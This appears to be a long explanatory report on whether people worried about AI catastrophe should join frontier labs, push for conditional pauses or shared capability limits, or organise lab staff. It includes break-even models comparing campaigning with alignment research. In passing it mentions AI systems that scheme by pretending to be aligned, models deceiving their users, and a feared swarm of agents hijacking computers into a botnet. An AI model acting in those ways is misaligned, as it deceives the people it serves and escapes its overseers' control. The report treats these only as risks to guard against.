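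Some critics say that alignment research inside labs does harm because it makes models good enough to sell without making superintelligence safe. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) considers this a fair concern for an independent researcher choosing a topic, but not a reason to refuse a lab job. Halberstadt argues that if a worried engineer turns the job down, an equally talented one who doesn't care about extinction will take it. The lab will move just as fast, but the replacement may patch over faults in current models instead of looking for methods that could work on superintelligence, as the worried engineer would have done.

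This argument depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work, and it is hard to reconcile with Alexander's. If labs can easily replace anyone who leaves, quitting doesn't slow a careful company down, so it doesn't use up the lead that Plan C requires. If good staff are hard to replace, quitting does damage Plan C, but joining must also speed up the race. Both arguments can hold only if labs can find plenty of skilled people but few who are also worried. A resignation would then weaken a careful company's concern for safety but hardly slow it down.

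Labs probably can't replace people quite as easily as Halberstadt suggests. They pay very high salaries and hire quickly, which would make little sense if equally good candidates were always waiting. The person they hire is also likely to be somewhat better than the next candidate. A better hire lowers the risk further if the job reduces it, but raises it further if the job adds to it.

Staff can also influence the company's decisions, for example by arguing for delaying a release or giving safety teams more computing power, and those decisions may spread to other companies. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks over the following year. CA23 also says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely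 useful for influencing governments.

But this is evidence of what a company's leaders can do, and few recruits will ever lead one. A new engineer at Anthropic joins thousands of other employees, most of whom have no say over when it releases a model. The chance of influence is a weak reason to accept a junior job that does harm in other ways. It is a stronger reason for someone who would run a safety team or write the rules for a release, though such a person could also come to share the company's views.

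The remaining reason is the hope of being present at a critical moment, and Plan C relies heavily on it. A company with six months to spare couldn't spend half of them hiring and training alignment researchers. It would need a trusted team already in place, with access to its most sensitive models, and people prepared to insist on the halt just when its models were most valuable. Anthropic's public shareholders might strongly oppose it. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made proposals for slowing development that stop well short of a halt, and Lifland reports that he still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

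Staff could pressure reluctant leaders by threatening to quit together. Halberstadt argues that a resignation affects the employer and the public far more than an announcement that someone turned down a job at Anthropic. He advises people to name their red lines publicly before they start. A public commitment answers part of Joe Rogero's objection that insiders may wait too long because no moment looks decisive. An engineer who has promised to leave if the company drops a particular safeguard will find it harder to justify staying once that happens.

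Even so, the chance to be inside a lab at a critical moment later is a poor justification for doing harmful work now. An engineer who spends three years speeding up pretraining for that chance does harm in each of those years. The benefit comes only if the engineer is still employed when the moment arrives, recognises it, and has enough standing to affect what happens. An alignment researcher risks much less by waiting, because alignment work may be useful in the meantime.

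### Choosing a role

The type of job therefore matters at least as much as the choice of company. Most jobs at a frontier lab help it build more powerful models or become more successful, which speeds up the race. This is true of sales, fundraising and recruitment as well as research on larger models. Work on alignment, security, testing for dangerous abilities and policy more plausibly reduces the risk, although some of it also makes the company's products more attractive.

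A sensible rule for most people is to avoid work that mainly brings powerful AI sooner while nobody knows how to make it safe. Someone who accepts Plan C in full might break this rule to keep a careful company in front. To justify that, they would need to be confident that the company is more careful than its rivals, that it will stay so under pressure, and that its extra speed won't simply make those rivals go faster. Another argument for speed is that if companies slow down now while the world's supply of AI chips keeps growing, they could later move much faster through the most dangerous stage. This argument concerns the timing of progress across the whole industry, so it gives little guidance to a single engineer.

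The terms of employment matter too, especially for anyone counting on being able to resign and speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry, but another company could try something similar. Pay can hold people back even without such an agreement. Employees usually receive their shares in stages, so leaving a year earlier often means losing a large sum. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but others may find they can't bring themselves to do the same.

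Before accepting a job at a lab, a worried person would do well to decide what would make them leave and to save enough money to do so. Both are easier before colleagues and a large salary become part of daily life. Someone who keeps shares after leaving may also find it harder to get work with a government or an independent tester that wants neutral staff.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith chose to work inside an AI lab after years of studying the danger. He explained his decision on 3 November 2025, three days after leaving Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he was about to start work on Claude's "character/constitution/spec", the account of what sort of agent Claude should be and how it should behave.

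Carlsmith had joined the foundation full-time at the beginning of 2019 and later led a team that examined its main beliefs about AI. An early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He also wrote reports on AI systems that seek power and on "scheming" systems, which pretend to be aligned so that they can pursue other goals later, so he had considered the risk before he made his decision.

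Carlsmith thinks AI poses a substantial risk to humanity. He supports what he calls capability restraint, which means finding ways to hold back frontier AI development and, if necessary, halt it indefinitely. He went to Anthropic because he thought that helping to specify Claude's character could reduce the danger and might be the most useful thing he could do at the time, though he acknowledged his uncertainty.

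His reason is closest to the research argument, since the job let him directly help shape a frontier model. An outsider can publish suggestions about how Claude should behave, but Anthropic decides which to use. The value of the job still depends on whether training can reliably give a model the character its designers describe, which MIRI doubts.

Carlsmith discusses the objection that people who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them, because the companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. The objection is serious for campaigners and regulators, but less so for someone skilled at shaping a model's behaviour, provided that enough other people work on restraint.

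Carlsmith also considers the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could lead the community's members to think alike. The worry grows with each hire, because later safety researchers may add less than the first few did, and each one leaves one fewer independent critic outside the company. Carlsmith intended to keep thinking and writing independently and said he spoke only for himself, though he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

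## Positions in between: conditional pauses, agreed limits and organised staff

Carlsmith has continued to write about how to restrain AI development since joining Anthropic. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to restrain development as one of the main things safety depends on, along with safety research and good estimates of the risk. Companies have options between racing ahead and stopping permanently, and several people described such options in some detail in the autumn of 2026.

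### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered Alexander's *Against SURA* on 3 November, three days after it appeared. Irving describes in detail the kind of unilateral pause he thinks Alexander should have argued against.

A pause could start with a single frontier lab announcing that it has stopped capabilities work. The halt could cover only the lab's largest training runs, or also small experiments meant to make models more capable. If the lab stops only the large runs, it can keep finding better methods and apply them all when it resumes, so its rivals would have reason to doubt that it had given anything up.

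The lab would define the pause itself. If several companies had to agree on a definition, they could spend months arguing about what counts as capabilities research. One company can name the teams and projects that will stop, with less disruption to everything else. The lab would also say it wanted to work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and align it with whatever they did.

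In a conditional pause, a lab would stop training new models but keep all its staff. Capabilities researchers would move to alignment, or to products so that the company could keep earning money from its existing models. If other companies didn't stop too, the lab would still have those researchers and would start training again.

This costs much less than stopping for good. Take Alder and Birch again, the careful company with a six-month lead and its careless rival. Suppose Alder stops for two months, Birch carries on, and Alder resumes with four months of its lead left. In the earlier invented example, humanity's chance of survival was 90% with a global pause, 40% if Alder could use its whole lead and 10% if it had none. If every month of lead is worth the same, losing two of the six lowers the 40% to 30%. Alder's experiment then breaks even if it raises the chance of a global pause from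 20% to about 33%:

0.33 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5

A permanent halt had to raise that chance to 50%, but a one-month trial would need to raise it only to about 27%, or less if the reassigned researchers made progress on alignment. Even a rise of seven percentage points is a lot to expect from one company's pause, though, and a very short pause might not impress Birch at all.

Irving also disputes that companies would agree more readily to a conditional pause than to an actual one, even though a conditional pause requires nothing of them until their rivals join. He argues that a company promising to pause if its rivals do is agreeing to act later on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and why, which is "not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on". If Birch hasn't begun a large training run for two months, it may have paused, or it may be waiting for chips. Alder's managers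 would have to halt their most valuable project on a guess, whereas to pause outright they would only have to make a decision about their own company.

Irving's plan has the same problem at the end, because Alder has to judge whether Birch is following before it can decide to resume. But while the evidence is unclear, a company that has already paused stays paused, whereas one that has only promised to join a pause once the others have stopped keeps training. That seems a real advantage for Irving's version, though managers who are losing money every week may conclude early that the others haven't stopped.

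Whether rivals would follow depends on what they want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that's right, Birch will take advantage of Alder's pause. But a company that truly fears extinction shouldn't want to race on alone, since its own system could kill everyone. It would rather pause if the others do, and only mistrust prevents it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did. Irving's plan could work among companies that mean this, but it would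 fail against a rival that thinks the danger is small.

Lifland proposes a similar sequence for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. A country has more time to try this than a company does. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, while their lead over Chinese models is at most 6 to 12 months.

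Some people doubt that AI development could resume after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would turn into a long slump once investors lost confidence. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of worry hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Grace is more convincing about the long run. Investors could still punish a single company that stopped for two months, and its managers would know this when deciding whether to pause.

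A pause that a company defines for itself is also easy to fake. When Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could distinguish the delay from the normal interval between models. Rivals would want the same question answered before making concessions themselves.

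A worried employee who accepts Irving's plan doesn't need to resign. They would press managers for a pause and, if they did capabilities work, agree to change jobs when the pause came. But an engineer can't pause a company, and moving to a product team may not help much if the products' revenue later funds larger training runs.

### Limits that all the labs would keep

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI prefer arrangements in which nobody has to stop first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research drastically that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, or botnet.

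Even so, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

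Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models are far more informative, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Alexander gives the same reason for a leading company to wait until late in development before using its lead to slow down, but Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down together so that no company has to fall behind.

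*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would make some of this compulsory. The law would include testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a lab would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grew, or as people became more capable. They want a limit even on well-behaved systems because, they say, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits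 on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

In 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, "so we have to get it right". Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast models improve, while OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable they become. OpenAI's version is closer to a moratorium, at least in principle. If no lab could show that its safeguards were good enough for the next step, no lab could build more capable models, possibly for years. But Altman and Brockman measure the limit by how far superintelligence exceeds people, so the first limit could be set above human ability, which would be too late if MIRI is right about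 superintelligence.

### What to measure and who checks

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A limit has to be expressed as a number, and in November he proposed a measure called perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

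Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For each piece of text xᵢ, the model assigns a probability p to the piece that really comes next, given everything before it. Its loss, L, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over N pieces:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 4. Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring what its models do.

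Under MIRI's plan to limit the computation used in training, the limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve. A limit on perplexity has the clear advantage that it can stay fixed, because perplexity measures the result of training.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, which labs rarely share. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from how well it does. Loss measures only the model produced by pretraining, the first stage.

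His last objection is the most damaging. A lab that had reached its perplexity limit could put all its spare computing power into reinforcement learning. Its models might then become much better at AI research, the ability Kaplan and Pachocki most want to keep under human control, without any change in the official perplexity figure. MIRI's treaty deals with this by also limiting further training of existing models, and a shared limit among labs would need a similar rule.

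Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but they are harder to compare between companies, and outsiders can't calculate them without access to a company's records.

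That makes the evaluators important, and their first results were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but removing the evidence leaves rivals to take METR's word for what is happening inside Anthropic. METR also found that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

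Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement not to train better models can look like that. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause raises this problem most acutely. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Pachocki's plan may be legally safer because each lab would adopt the limits individually, but a lab that has signed nothing can also drop its limits more easily.

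In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but points out that Amodei's company is winning it. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that keeps companies in the same order appeals most to the company in front. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

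For a worried employee, shared limits are mostly a reason to stay, because labs would need people to build the measurements, test the safeguards and say honestly when a model wasn't ready. Others could do this work outside the labs, at METR. The limits would fail if a serious competitor refused them, or if companies judged their own safeguards and always approved them. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades should be especially wary of limits that loosen as the labs grow more confident.

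### Staying to press for a slowdown

Staff can also try to change what their companies want. The lab employees' petition of July 2026, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked for an international effort to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools". People who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign it, because it asks for the means to slow down later. Two months later, Amodei used a phrase from the petition as the title of an essay and linked to the petition's website. He gives other reasons for changing his mind, so the petition may only have shown him that many of his own staff would approve.

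In November Alexander made a case for worried staff to organise, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff brings such employees together. Organising fits his defence of Plan C, because staff who stay don't reduce their company's lead, and if they organise at several companies they might help bring about the mutual pause he prefers.

Staff are more powerful when they act together, mainly because a company can ignore one resignation but can't easily replace several hundred experienced researchers at once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. This shows how much power a lab's staff can have, but they used it to defend their chief executive, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. A campaign for a slowdown would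 ask staff to act against their financial interests.

In 2018, Google's staff successfully opposed the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including Palantir. If staff at one AI lab won a similar dispute, a rival could do the work instead, so a campaign across several labs would be much more useful.

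Employees who don't want to walk out alone could sign pledges that take effect only when enough colleagues have signed. For example, they could promise to refuse work on the next large training run if 300 others make the same promise. Someone they trust would keep the names secret until then. This would be a conditional pause by staff instead of companies, and it avoids much of the difficulty Irving describes, because counting signatures is far easier than guessing what a rival company is doing.

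American labour law protects some of this activity. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not fire seven machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. In 1978 it ruled that this protection can cover political appeals if they are closely enough connected to the workers' interests as employees.

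AI staff can easily show that connection if they protest together about exhausting hours before a release, or about managers who punish people for raising safety concerns. But if they protest that the next model could kill everyone, they are objecting mainly to the product. They could reply that they would die too, and another provision does protect people who stop work because of abnormally dangerous conditions. However, it refers to conditions at the place of employment, and courts expect objective evidence of the danger, so a judge probably wouldn't apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet.

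Criticising the product in public is even riskier. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians whose leaflets attacked the quality of their station's programmes but didn't mention their dispute over working conditions. AI staff who publicly call their company's models dangerous could lose protection in the same way, so it would be safer to connect the complaint to their own treatment at work where they honestly can.

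The 1935 Act also leaves out supervisors and managers. Hubinger leads a team, so it probably doesn't cover him or many of the other senior people whose warnings carry the most weight. Forming a union would help only to a limited extent, because an employer has to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to develop, and it can permanently replace people who strike for economic reasons.

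The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, cover employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An alignment researcher is therefore more likely to qualify than someone in pretraining. The law protects these employees if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, but it doesn't give anyone a right to refuse work. Google DeepMind's staff in London come under British law instead.

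Someone who joins a campaign like this must accept some risk of dismissal and be willing to sign demands that could lower the value of their shares. The campaign will fail if too few colleagues join, or if the most worried people resign before it is large enough to matter. A pretraining researcher who joins should decide at the start how long to give the campaign before refusing to make models more capable.

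## What a high probability of catastrophe implies for a choice of action

People who see similar odds of catastrophe often respond differently. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and he defends a unilateral pause. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and then joined Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin in July 2025 that the odds of things going well were roughly 50/50 even if humanity stayed reckless.

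Irving's figure is an overall estimate, so it already includes the chance that governments or companies stop in time, while Karnofsky's applies only if they carry on badly. To choose between campaigning for a pause and working in a lab, a person has to estimate separately how dangerous the race is, how likely a pause is, and how much a pause would help.

### Campaigning compared with lab work

A simple model with invented numbers makes the comparison easier. Let q be the chance that the world gets an effective pause, R the risk of catastrophe if the race goes on, and S the risk under a pause. The total risk, which is what P(doom) estimates, is:

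qS + (1 − q)R

Suppose a campaigner raises the chance of a pause by a small amount, a. In those extra cases humanity faces the risk S instead of R, so the total risk falls by a(R − S). A safety researcher in a lab might instead lower R by an amount b. That helps only if no pause comes, so the total risk falls by (1 − q)b. The two people do equal good when:

a/b = (1 − q)/(R − S)

This ratio is the number of percentage points the campaigner must add to the chance of a pause to match each point the researcher takes off the risk of the race. A low ratio favours campaigning.

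| Chance of a pause (q) | Risk in the race (R) | Risk under a pause (S) | Total risk | Break-even ratio (a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 87% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 51% | 30% | 50% | 4.5 |

Pessimism about the race favours campaigning for a pause only if a pause would be much safer. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% under the race and 20% under a pause, a campaigner needs to raise the chance of a pause by only 1.4 percentage points to match work inside the field. If the risks are 90% and 80%, the campaigner needs to raise it by 9.5 points, the same as for someone who puts the risks at 20% and 10%.

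P(doom) is 50% in both of the last two rows, but the ratios differ by a factor of seven. Two people who share Irving's overall estimate could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

*Cutting AI Safety down to size* takes a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe as enough to support a pause, and treats differences above that level as mostly irrelevant to action. The 5% threshold is reasonable for choosing which policy to support, but not for deciding how to spend one's time. If the race carries a 5% risk, a pause carries a 1% risk, and the chance of a pause is 5%, the break-even ratio is about 24. Someone with these estimates could sensibly vote for a pause and work on alignment.

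*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* makes a similar claim, but a commenter who works on setting priorities strongly disagrees. The commenter would rather have credible estimates than billions of dollars to spend on reducing the risk, because the estimates can determine whether an action helps or harms. For example, racing ahead of a dangerous rival may be worthwhile if the main threat is how the rival would use AI, but disastrous if it is losing control of one's own system.

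### How much safer a pause would be

KatjaGrace thinks the downsides of regulating AI too heavily are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too lightly. On that view, R is far above S for any plausible pause. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Anyone who agrees should count a permanent halt as a catastrophe too, which makes S higher. This is a serious objection to a pause for someone who thinks the race carries a 20% risk, but a much weaker one for someone who puts the risk at 90%. Even if a pause had a 50% chance of becoming permanent, and a 20% risk of some other catastrophe if it didn't, S would be only 60%.

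Halting AI would also leave other dangers in place. *P(doom | no AGI) > 0* (hadad, 2026) describes a scenario in which researchers work out how to make mirror life within 10 to 20 years and somebody releases it about five years later. These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might not recognise them. If the danger were just as great without a pause, it would raise both R and S and make little difference to the choice. But a safe superintelligence might prevent it, in which case the danger would raise only S.

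Suppose a long pause adds a 10% chance of catastrophe from such dangers. For the pessimist in the first row of the table, S rises from 20% to 28%, and the break-even ratio rises from 1.4 to about 1.5. For the mildly worried person in the second row, S rises from 10% to 19%, just below the 20% risk of racing, and the ratio rises to 95. The objection therefore nearly eliminates the mildly worried person's case for campaigning but hardly affects the pessimist's.

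A pause that is badly designed or easy to get around could also have a high S. Limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve. Carlsmith also worries that an international pause could concentrate power or give authoritarian regimes an advantage.

The length of the pause matters most to people who think alignment is extremely hard. If the research needs 30 years, a five-year pause might reduce the risk only from 90% to 85%, and the break-even ratio would be 19. MIRI avoids this problem by asking for a halt with no fixed end. But such a halt is harder to win than a short one, so believing that a long pause is necessary also implies a smaller q.

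### Pessimism about alignment and pessimism about coordination

A person can have a high P(doom) because they think researchers won't learn to make superintelligence safe, or because they think companies and governments won't stop its development. Pessimism about alignment means a high R, and pessimism about coordination means a low q. These two kinds of pessimism usually favour opposite choices about what to work on.

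The researcher's effect, b, has been constant in the model so far, but it probably depends on how hard the problem is. For example, if a breakthrough in alignment halved the odds of catastrophe, it would lower a 50% risk (odds of 1 to 1) to 33%, but a 99% risk (odds of 99 to 1) only to 98%.

If each unit of research shifts the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) by a small fixed amount k, then:

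b ≈ kR(1 − R)

The factor R(1 − R) is 0.25 when R is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The same work therefore removes about 25 times as much risk for someone who puts the danger at 50% as for someone who puts it at 99%. Nobody knows whether alignment research works this way. Progress might depend on one idea that solves most of the problem. But the pattern seems plausible if the problem has many separate parts, because solving one part achieves little while the others are still likely to kill everyone.

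People who despair of alignment have good reason to try something else. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* suggests persuading much of the field to move from capabilities to safety, or getting countries to cooperate on building many narrow AI systems instead of a general one. MIRI made a similar change, expecting in its 2024 strategy to prioritize policy and communications over research.

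But campaigning suffers in the same way when the chance of a pause is very small. Doubling the odds of a pause raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. If a campaigner shifts the log-odds of a pause by a small amount j, the gain is a ≈ jq(1 − q). Putting both effects into the earlier comparison gives a new break-even point:

j/k = R(1 − R) / [q(R − S)]

| Outlook | q | R | S | Break-even ratio (j/k) |
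|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild worry | 5% | 20% | 10% | 32 |
| Even odds in the race | 5% | 50% | 20% | 17 |
| Strong pessimism about alignment | 5% | 90% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Near-certain catastrophe in the race | 5% | 99% | 20% | 0.25 |
| The same, with almost no chance of a pause | 0.5% | 99% | 20% | 2.5 |

If the race carries a 99% risk of catastrophe and a pause has a 5% chance of happening, campaigning is the better choice even if the campaigner shifts the odds only a third as much as the researcher. That advantage disappears if the chance of a pause is 0.5%. Someone who is extremely pessimistic about both alignment and coordination gets little guidance from P(doom), because both kinds of work look nearly hopeless and the choice depends on which is slightly less so.

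Low hopes for coordination don't make the race any safer, though. Carlsmith complains that people who oppose restraint often fail to face this. If they admit that humanity can survive some realistic futures only by slowing down, he says, their position for those futures is that "our plan is to die". He especially wants governments to be able to slow AI down, even if they don't yet do so. That seems sensible when nobody knows R, because the ability would be very valuable if the danger turned out to be near the top of the range.

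### Side effects, skills and doubtful estimates

Real projects usually affect both the chance of a global pause and humanity's chances without one. Mowshowitz thinks many actions that help bring about a pause also improve humanity's chances if there isn't one. An alignment researcher who discovers that a model is deceiving its users may help fix the model and also give governments a reason to act. Irving's conditional pause is also meant to improve both chances.

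Side effects can also make otherwise useful work harmful. For the pessimist with q at 5%, R at 90% and S at 20%, a safety team that lowers R by 0.1 percentage points reduces total risk by 0.095 points. But if the team also makes its company look so responsible that the chance of a pause falls by 0.15 points, that adds 0.105 points of risk, slightly more than the team's work removed. With R at 20% and S at 10%, the same team would still do good, because losing a pause would matter much less. How often safety teams have such an effect is disputed.

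A person's skills can easily outweigh these considerations. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and he then set up an institute to bring in other mathematicians. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman admits a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more good than better theory, but thinks everyone is needed. Gowers calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

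That figure is for mathematicians as a group, and it shows that their work is worth doing, but not that it is the best choice for each of them. Tsimerman's choice still makes sense, because a treaty may have an enormous effect while one mathematician has almost no influence over whether governments sign it. For the pessimist in the table, lowering R by 0.1 points is worth as much as raising the chance of an effective pause by about 0.14 points. A brilliant mathematician with no gift for politics might well find it easier to lower R.

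All these calculations depend on numbers that nobody can measure. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of dealing with a complicated question by deciding to "make up a number". Vitalik says he has only medium confidence in his own views and thinks anyone more confident about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

Breaking the estimate into parts doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. *What are the odds?* (2025) criticises a model that divides humanity's chance of survival into four layers of safety, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Measures against an epidemic, such as masks and border closures, work independently, so each can help whether or not the others are in place. The AI model multiplies the guesses for each layer together, so small changes in them can produce a large change in the total. Giving each layer a 50% chance of failing makes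 the total risk 6%, while 80% makes it 41%.

Uncertainty about R should also make extreme pessimists more willing to support alignment research. Suppose someone is 90% sure that R is 99% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. R(1 − R) then averages about 0.034, more than three times its value when R is 99%. About three-quarters of the benefit they can expect from alignment research comes from the 10% chance that R is 50%.

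### When someone thinks doom is nearly certain

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive and suggested that people try to help it "die with dignity". He was urging people to keep working, although the phrase sounds like resignation. Ladish explains in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that Yudkowsky wanted people to do whatever most increased the log-odds of survival. By that measure, raising humanity's chance from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%.

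According to *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, people who want humanity to survive but think nothing they do can make that likely tend to give up. To avoid this, they could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that there is more hope than the evidence supports. Yudkowsky instead changed the goal to one they could still make progress on.

Ladish accepts the goal but finds the language "demotivating and depressing". Ladish wants people to look for the AI equivalent of an "out", which in card games is a card still to come that would let a losing player win. This fits the calculation about uncertainty, in which most of the value of alignment research came from the less likely case where the problem is easier than it looks. Looking for outs can go wrong if people keep choosing convenient assumptions, because a plan that needs three independent pieces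 of luck, each with a 10% chance, has only a one in a thousand chance of working.

Log-odds are also better for measuring progress than for choosing between gambles. Suppose one policy would definitely give humanity a 5% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to give it a 1% or a 20% chance. The second policy gives an average chance of 10.5%, more than double the first. The first has slightly better average log-odds, but someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second.

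A desperate scheme can reduce humanity's chance of survival even when doom is nearly certain, so it is dangerous to conclude that nothing is lost by trying one. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and a scheme has a 0.5% chance of saving everyone but eliminates every other chance of survival if it fails. Trying it would halve humanity's chances. Such a gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is greater than the chance of survival without it.

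Desperate schemes are an even worse mistake if the pessimist might be wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1%, but gives a 10% chance that it is 50%, should put the overall chance at 5.9%. Five of those percentage points come from the possibility that they have overestimated the danger. Deceiving the public or sabotaging a rival could ruin that better chance, because it might depend on people still trusting each other enough to cooperate. Yudkowsky rejected desperate schemes in the same essay because he thought they usually did harm and took resources away from more realistic work. He also argued against lying to keep people calm.

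A high P(doom) doesn't make one person's efforts more effective. People discussing *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* disagree about whether an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is negligible, given how many others are working on it. The model can't settle that, but someone choosing between two jobs only needs to know which would have the larger effect, even if both effects are tiny.

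A summary of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* gives another reason to doubt how much any of this work achieves. If humanity faced a 50% risk of extinction every century, surviving this one would gain it only about one more century on average. At 1% a century, it would gain 99. A persistently high risk therefore lowers the value of both campaigning and lab work, so it affects the choice between them only if one makes humanity safer for good. A temporary pause is at a disadvantage unless researchers use it to solve the problem.

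### When someone thinks the race is inevitable

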